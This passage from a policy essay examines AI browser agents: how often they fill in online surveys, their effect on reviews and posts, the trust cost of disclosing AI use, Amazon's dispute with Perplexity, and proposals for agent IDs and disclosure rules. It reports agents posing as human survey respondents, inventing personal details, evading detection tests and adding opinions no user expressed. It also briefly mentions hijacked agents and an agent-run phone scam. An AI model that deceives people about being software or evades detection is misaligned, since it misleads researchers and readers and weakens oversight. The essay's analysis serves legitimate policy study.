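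A study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, found even fewer agents. Among 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, Prolific's detector flagged 11–16% on MTurk and at most 1% anywhere else. The flagged answers were so poor that they looked more like the output of old-fashioned scripts than of AI agents. Prolific paid for the study and has an interest in the result. Westwood also objected that outsiders cannot check the company's detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* But Zhang and colleagues, who used their own tests, found the same pattern with different numbers, with Prolific close to the human baseline and MTurk far worse.

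Neither study shows who owned the accounts. Some may have belonged to real people who had delegated the work, and others to fraudsters running many accounts at once. Xu and Malkin found signs of such fraud on MTurk, where 41% of their participants came from closely related network addresses, compared with none on Prolific. They don't think any participant used a browser agent, because they collected the data in mid-2025, before such agents were widely available.

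Zhang and colleagues also showed that suspect respondents can change a survey's result. People who failed the tests rated the use of AI in surveys as more ethical than those who passed, which raised the MTurk average. The higher ratings may have been sincere, though, since someone who lets AI answer surveys may see nothing wrong with it.

### Workers known to be real

The firmest evidence about real accounts concerns chatbots rather than agents. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) matched 712,930 submissions by survey workers with ChatGPT histories the workers had donated. Workers had used AI on only 1% of the submissions, and that share did not detectably rise in more than three years. Yet 68% of these workers had used AI on a study at least once, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. People who donate their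 chat histories may be more honest than average, so the true rate could be higher.

The platforms almost always paid for AI-assisted work, even when a study had forbidden AI. A worker who switched from pasting in a chatbot's answers to letting an agent complete the whole survey would have little reason to expect the platform to refuse payment.

Identity checks don't stop survey participants from using agents. CloudResearch, which runs a survey platform, requires government ID and a matching selfie, and argues that an agent would need a stolen identity or a compromised account to get in. The checks are a good defence against invented people, but a real member can pass them, start a survey and hand it to an agent, much as a student can with a quiz. This requires no stolen identity or compromised account, because the agent takes over after the check.

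Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that such shared sessions can be hard to detect. When a person helped OpenAI's Atlas through the survey, the tests detected it only 67% of the time, although a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered that figure. They also tested an agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance. It was never detected, but it cost $6.23 to earn $1. A worker who only wants to save time is unlikely to use such an agent.

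### Reviews, posts and messages

A review from a real account is more convincing than one from a fake account because the real account has a purchase history. If a customer tells an agent what was wrong with a kettle and the agent writes it up, readers lose little. But if the customer just says "review everything I bought this year", the agent has to make up experiences with products it has never used, and the shop will still show that the reviewer bought them.

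None of the survey experiments studied reviews, but they give some idea of how undisclosed agents might affect them. Westwood's agent invented consistent details, such as rents and children, for fictional people, and inventing a plausible complaint about a lid is no harder. Xu and Malkin found that answers probably written by a chatbot were longer than the rest and raised a median of four themes rather than one, but resembled each other more. Reviews written this way might look more thorough but be less useful to a shopper, because ten of them would contain fewer independent observations than ten short reviews from people.

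An agent may also volunteer opinions. Xu and Malkin's survey ended with an optional comment box, which most people skipped or answered briefly. Claude filled it in 6 times out of 35, often praising the survey even though its user had expressed no view on it. It sometimes added that an AI agent had written the answers.

When an agent writes a post or message, someone may spend time answering it, which rarely happens with reviews. This is clearest in course discussions, which Blackboard lists among the activities that agents can complete in a student's account. A classmate who writes a careful reply to an agent's post is helping nobody, and the teacher may misjudge what the group has understood. The same could happen on a support forum or in a marketplace chat. Studies of surveys can't show how often this happens or how much people mind.

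### What happens to trust when people find out

People trust someone less after learning that they used AI. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, covering several kinds of work, from writing messages to making art. Trust fell in every experiment, according to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*. It fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

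Earlier research on news supports the same conclusion. Darden School of Business' *AI disclosure dilemma* describes experiments from 2022 in which people believed news less when they knew AI had written it.

Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the person admitted it. Honesty is therefore the better choice for someone who expects to be found out, but not for someone who doesn't. If disclosure costs an amount of trust *d*, exposure costs *e*, and the chance of exposure is *q*, then disclosure pays only when:

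*q* > *d* / *e*

In a made-up example where exposure harms a user one and a half times as much as disclosure, disclosing is the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 67%. An agent in the user's own browser is hard to detect, so for most messages the chance is probably far lower. A survey worker who admits to using AI also risks losing a payment that the platform would almost certainly have made. Under these conditions, disclosure puts honest users at a disadvantage to dishonest ones, who usually face no consequences. Readers may then trust unlabelled messages more than they should, because only people willing to accept that disadvantage label theirs.

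This argument goes beyond the evidence. Schilke and Reimann studied people who used AI in their work, and a seller may not care who typed a $20 offer as long as the buyer pays. The experiments also compared disclosure with exposure, which differs from a vague suspicion that a message came from software. The penalty may shrink as agents become common, a question the University of Arizona's account of the research leaves open.

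How much trust a user loses by disclosing an agent also depends on who receives the disclosure. A signature in the web request is visible to the site but not to the seller or classmate who reads the message. A user could therefore be open with the site without losing other people's trust, unless the site shows them a label.

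## Should agents have to identify themselves?

An agent should probably have to identify itself when it pays, posts or writes to someone. Requiring it to do so on every page is harder to justify, because that would mostly help sites block agents. In a logged-in account, the site already knows who the user is, so disclosure would add only that software is acting and which company runs that software. Much of the dispute is about what the site may do with that information.

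### Consent, accountability and scale

Supporters of a duty to identify agents base it on a site's right to decide whom it deals with. In the letter that preceded Amazon's lawsuit, Kaba argued that transparency protects a shop's right to monitor agents and to restrict those that spoil the shopping experience or endanger customers' data. Transparency also lets the shop and the agent's operator discuss problems. A shop can't do any of this if it doesn't know an agent is there.

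The right has limits, since a shop doesn't normally ask who wrote a customer's shopping list. But knowing about an agent is different from refusing it, so someone could think shops should have to admit agents and still want shops to know about them.

Accountability is a separate argument for identification. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare identification to a car's licence plate, which connects the car to someone who can answer for it. They also note that when a service requires an account, an agent's actions can already be traced to the user. In a logged-in account, identification therefore mostly adds the operator's name. Suppose an agent misreads a size chart and orders the wrong raincoat for 400 customers. The shop sees 400 returns that seem unrelated. If it knew that one company's agent had placed all the orders, it could ask that company to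 fix the fault.

The third argument is that agents work at a speed and scale that people cannot match. An agent that checks 30 travel dates every hour makes 720 searches a day. However, a travel site can deal with this by limiting every account to, say, 100 searches a day, whoever makes them.

Such a limit doesn't help when many agents act alike. If one operator's model chooses the same raincoat for 50,000 customers within an hour, each account still looks normal. The shop needs the operator's name to see that the orders have a common cause. An operator's influence over many customers is therefore a better reason for disclosure than a single agent's speed.

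### Is an agent like a delivery app?

Amazon compares agents to delivery apps and online travel agencies, and wants to choose whether to take part, as restaurants and airlines can.

A restaurant has good reason to want that choice. The delivery app shows its own version of the menu, takes the diner's money and sends its own courier, so the restaurant may never learn who ordered. If the food arrives cold, the diner may blame the restaurant. Perplexity's earlier Buy with Pro feature, which ordered through Perplexity's own Amazon accounts, worked much like this. Kaba says Perplexity agreed at the time to stop offering the feature and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies agreed on terms.

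The comparison is weaker for Comet because the customer already has an Amazon account, pays Amazon's price and receives the parcel from Amazon. Perplexity doesn't resell or deliver the raincoat. Comet is more like a friend who phones in a restaurant order under the diner's name, and restaurants don't demand to be told that a friend is calling.

The case for agents identifying themselves is stronger if the operator has its own interest in the sale. An operator that earns commission from some brands can influence which sellers get orders, much as a delivery app can. The shop then has a reason to know about the operator, even though the customer has an account.

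Amazon also says that agents serve customers badly. An Amazon executive quoted by Retail Dive complained that third-party agents lack personalisation and shopping history and often get prices and delivery estimates wrong, though the executive expected Amazon to find ways to work with them. These faults seem more typical of a chatbot outside the account, since an agent in the customer's session opens the pages that Amazon serves to that customer. Such an agent can still overlook an option, and Kaba complains, for example, that Comet doesn't offer to add an item to an existing delivery. But customers can judge that for themselves, and identifying the agent to Amazon wouldn't fix the problem.

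### Is an agent like a browser?

Perplexity's supporters compare the agent to software that people use without asking a website's permission. The ACLU and the Knight Institute argue that a service "stands in the user's shoes" when, at the user's request, it opens what the user is allowed to open. EFF warns that if websites could forbid any tool that changes how people use a site, they could forbid password managers and screen readers. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* adds ad blockers to these examples. A site could ban ad blockers in its terms, then sue a browser company for not announcing that its browser contains one.

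The two briefs oppose liability under hacking law, which is much more severe than requiring agents to identify themselves, so their arguments apply only partly to disclosure. The screen reader example does apply, because a loosely worded requirement could force blind customers to reveal their disability to every shop. To avoid this, a law would need to cover software that chooses what to do and exclude software that only displays a page or fills in what the user has chosen.

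Comet's Assistant does choose, but how closely an agent resembles a browser depends on how much the user leaves to it:

- A user picks a raincoat and asks the agent to fill in the address. Ordinary browsers already do this.
- A user asks for a raincoat under $80 and approves the agent's choice before it pays. The agent does the searching, but a person decides to buy.
- A user asks the agent to keep the children in outdoor clothes for a year, then closes the laptop. The agent decides what to buy and when, and nobody reads the shop's warning that a coat runs small.

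The browser comparison fails when an agent chooses a year's worth of outdoor clothes, because the software is no longer carrying out a person's choices. Educated Guesswork favours user control but concedes that requests from a user's computer don't prove that the user is directing them, since an operator could send its own instructions through the agent's browser.

Even so, acting unattended is not enough to justify a duty to disclose, because nobody expects a human assistant who shops alone to identify themselves to the shop. Educated Guesswork points out that few people can afford such help and that agents could provide it much more cheaply. As with the identical raincoats, the better reason for disclosure is that one operator's agents can act for many people.

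The Ninth Circuit's ruling doesn't settle this policy question, although the Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed it as a win for user control.

### Would sites treat identified agents worse?

Perplexity expects sites to use disclosure against users. In its November 2025 post, quoted by Digital Commerce 360, it accused Amazon of being "more interested in serving you ads, sponsored results, and influencing your purchasing decisions". Amazon has since blocked Muse, so operators have good reason to expect some sites to refuse any agent they can recognise.

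Like Comet, Vivaldi and Brave send Chrome's user-agent string much of the time so that sites don't switch off features for them, according to Educated Guesswork. This is a good reason for Comet to keep Chrome's string, but it doesn't justify hiding the Assistant, because a separate signed header could name Perplexity without breaking the page.

A site can also admit an agent but treat it differently from a person. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) found that sites can recognise agents and show them different content. A shop might give agents a simpler page or quote them a higher price, and a user who had delegated the whole errand would see only the result.

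Sellers can gain a lot when prices are harder to compare. EFF cites an estimate that obstacles to airfare comparison services cost consumers $7.3 billion a year, with some fares rising by more than 20%. The figure comes from a brief supporting Perplexity, and it concerns comparison services rather than agents in customers' accounts. But it suggests that the competition objection to disclosure is about more than Amazon's advertising.

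The privacy objection is weaker for logged-in users if the agent names only its operator, because the shop already knows the customer and learns only that they use Comet. That could still be sensitive if the agent was made for, say, people with a particular illness.

Requiring agents to identify themselves would be unlikely to reduce how much shops monitor customers who don't use agents. Shops would still record how people type and scroll to detect agents that ignored the requirement.

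### Journalists and researchers

A duty to identify agents would interfere with research that depends on looking like an ordinary customer. EFF describes a study that used browser automation to send booking enquiries to Airbnb hosts. The hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than identical guests with distinctively white names. ProPublica's journalists wrote a program that imitated an Amazon shopper without a Prime membership, and found that Amazon's price ranking hid the best deals from many customers. If the software in either project had identified itself, the company could have treated it differently from an ordinary customer, and the researchers would then have learned only how the company treats investigators.

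Disclosure would do less damage to studies in which people share what they see. The ACLU describes volunteers who installed a special browser so that researchers could study their Facebook and YouTube feeds. A similar project at New York University collected political advertisements through a browser extension. Meta knew about the project and threatened it with legal action, so a duty to disclose would have changed little.

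Fear of a lawsuit can be enough to stop research. The ACLU cites a survey of 167 researchers that found more than 100 studies of the social network X had changed direction, stalled or ended. More than half of those interviewed said they feared X would sue them. The survey didn't cover disclosure rules, but penalties for failing to identify an agent would give platforms another reason to sue.

A disclosure law could exempt public-interest research. The Knight Institute has proposed that Congress protect such research from legal liability if it respects people's privacy. A court could easily apply an exemption to a university, but would have more trouble with a freelance journalist or with a fraudster who claimed to be one. Some exemption still seems necessary, because to find out whether a shop charges identified agents more, someone has to visit it with an agent that doesn't identify itself.

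### IDs for AI systems

Researchers proposed a more detailed form of identification before shopping agents were widely available. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested identifiers that show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one it is, along with an "agent card" containing further information. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea more fully later that year.

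Their ID has two parts. One is a string that identifies a single instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it. The other is information that helps people decide whether to deal with that instance, such as documentation, certificates and past incidents. An aircraft's tail number similarly leads to that aircraft's maintenance history.

Identifying the instance is useful because two copies of the same agent can behave differently. If a web page hijacks one customer's agent, a shop could report that agent's ID, and the operator could shut it down without disturbing anyone else. IDs could also connect an agent with any helpers it creates. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent runs a telephone scam by dividing the calls among several other agents, and investigators use the links between their IDs to trace the scam back to the user.

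An ID is of little use unless the recipient can check it. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the shop, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. The paper suggests countering each attack with existing tools, including encryption and digital signatures.

Chan and colleagues also describe serious risks. Companies could record the same ID on many sites, as they do with tracking cookies, and an agent that ran for months would reveal a lot about its user. People who run their own agents might lose access to services unless IDs were as easy to get as the free certificates that the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues to websites. If most agents dealt only with others that had IDs, people might have no real choice about using an ID.

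The 2024 paper therefore recommends limited experiments rather than a universal requirement. It finds IDs most justified when AI systems make large payments or contact people. A service could limit how many requests an agent without an ID makes, but should still give it access.

The 2025 follow-up by some of the same researchers divides the proposal into parts that a service could adopt separately. A service might ask for a link to a responsible person, for certificates, or for an ID. The link need not be public. The follow-up also proposes "agent channels", separate routes into a service that agents might prefer because they are faster or have higher limits. Walmart's Agent Gateway is similar.

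Companies have so far built something simpler than the researchers proposed. Web Bot Auth identifies the company that signs a request, and Cloudflare's Hashed User ID identifies an account on one site. A shop can't use either one to learn whether the same agent caused trouble elsewhere. This makes it harder to follow a user from site to site, but it also means one shop's report about a hijacked agent won't help the next shop recognize it.

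### Rules short of a general duty

Lawmakers don't have to choose between disclosure on every page and none at all. The table compares four rules that fall between the two.

| Rule | For the user | For the site | For the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose only when paying, posting or contacting someone | Undisclosed browsing, but perhaps a refusal at checkout | A record of who ran the agent for important actions | Few requests to sign |
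| Disclose, with a ban on unjustified blocking | Access with the agent they chose | Operators' names, but less freedom to refuse | Better access in return for openness |
| Prove good standing without a name | Less risk that a site singles out their agent | Assurance that someone vetted the agent, but no company to contact | Protection from rivals, after the cost of vetting |
| Stricter duty for hosted agents | Different treatment depending on the agent | Names for the agents that most often resemble thieves | Easy compliance, but a reason to switch to local agents |

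An agent could identify its operator only when it pays, posts or sends a message. For example, it could compare raincoats without identifying its operator, then do so when it placed the order. The shop would then have a record if the customer disputed the purchase. A review site could label reviews that came from agents. This fits Loosemore's advice to check signatures before important actions. Because an agent in the user's own browser may not send a signature, Loosemore also wants services to be able to undo what it does.

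A shop could let the agent do the searching but refuse its order. The user would have to finish the purchase by hand, which is annoying, but would still keep most of the time the agent saved. This rule wouldn't help sites with heavy search traffic or advertisements that nobody sees, because both problems arise before checkout.

A ban on unjustified blocking could encourage operators to identify their agents, which they will do willingly only if identified agents get through more often than hidden ones. Suppose fraud checks stop 10% of an operator's tasks when its agent is unidentified, and sites refuse 30% when the agent identifies itself. The operator will choose not to identify it. If the ban reduced refusals to 5%, identifying the agent would become the better choice.

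Senator Warner's bill offers large platforms and operators this kind of exchange. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, Warner also wants agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their client's interests first. That would answer part of the delivery-app argument, since an operator with that duty could not secretly favour brands that pay it.

Under a ban on refusing agents, it would be hard to decide which refusals are justified. A bank that fears mistaken transfers has a strong case, while a shop that dislikes losing advertising views has a weaker one. Both can cite security, so a regulator would have to examine the evidence. The ban would also have to cover worse prices and missing features, or a site could comply by giving agents a version too poor to be useful. Even a well-drafted ban would take away much of the choice Amazon says restaurants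 have.

An anonymous credential, like the one Rescorla and Barnes propose, would let an agent show that it is in good standing without giving its name. This would make it harder for a shop to single out a competitor's agent. The shop could still act against an abusive customer's account, but if one company's agent ordered 400 wrong raincoats for different customers, the shop could not tell that the same agent had placed all the orders.

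The vetting organisation could keep the operator's name and release it after a serious complaint. Chan and colleagues discuss such an intermediary in the 2025 paper, and compare it to internet providers that identify subscribers during criminal investigations. They also warn about certificates, using the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it. An agent's certificate could be just as misleading if the vetting organisation earned its money from the operators it approved. The organisation could also become a gatekeeper.

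**Local and hosted agents.** A law could require hosted agents to identify themselves and exempt local agents, at least while the local agents only read pages. Hosted agents can sign their requests more easily, and fraud checks stop them more often, so their users would gain more from identification.

But the browser's location is weak evidence of who is in control. Amazon's lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that the Assistant would stop if the user's computer lost its connection to Perplexity. Educated Guesswork agrees, but argues that Perplexity runs its models on its own servers for commercial reasons and could put a smaller model on the user's computer instead. Even then, Perplexity could change that model's behavior through updates.

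A rule based on where the browser runs would also be easy to avoid. An operator could move the browser to the user's laptop and keep making the decisions on its own servers, as Perplexity already does with Comet. An exemption for local agents would make most sense as a temporary measure, until they have a safe way to sign their requests.
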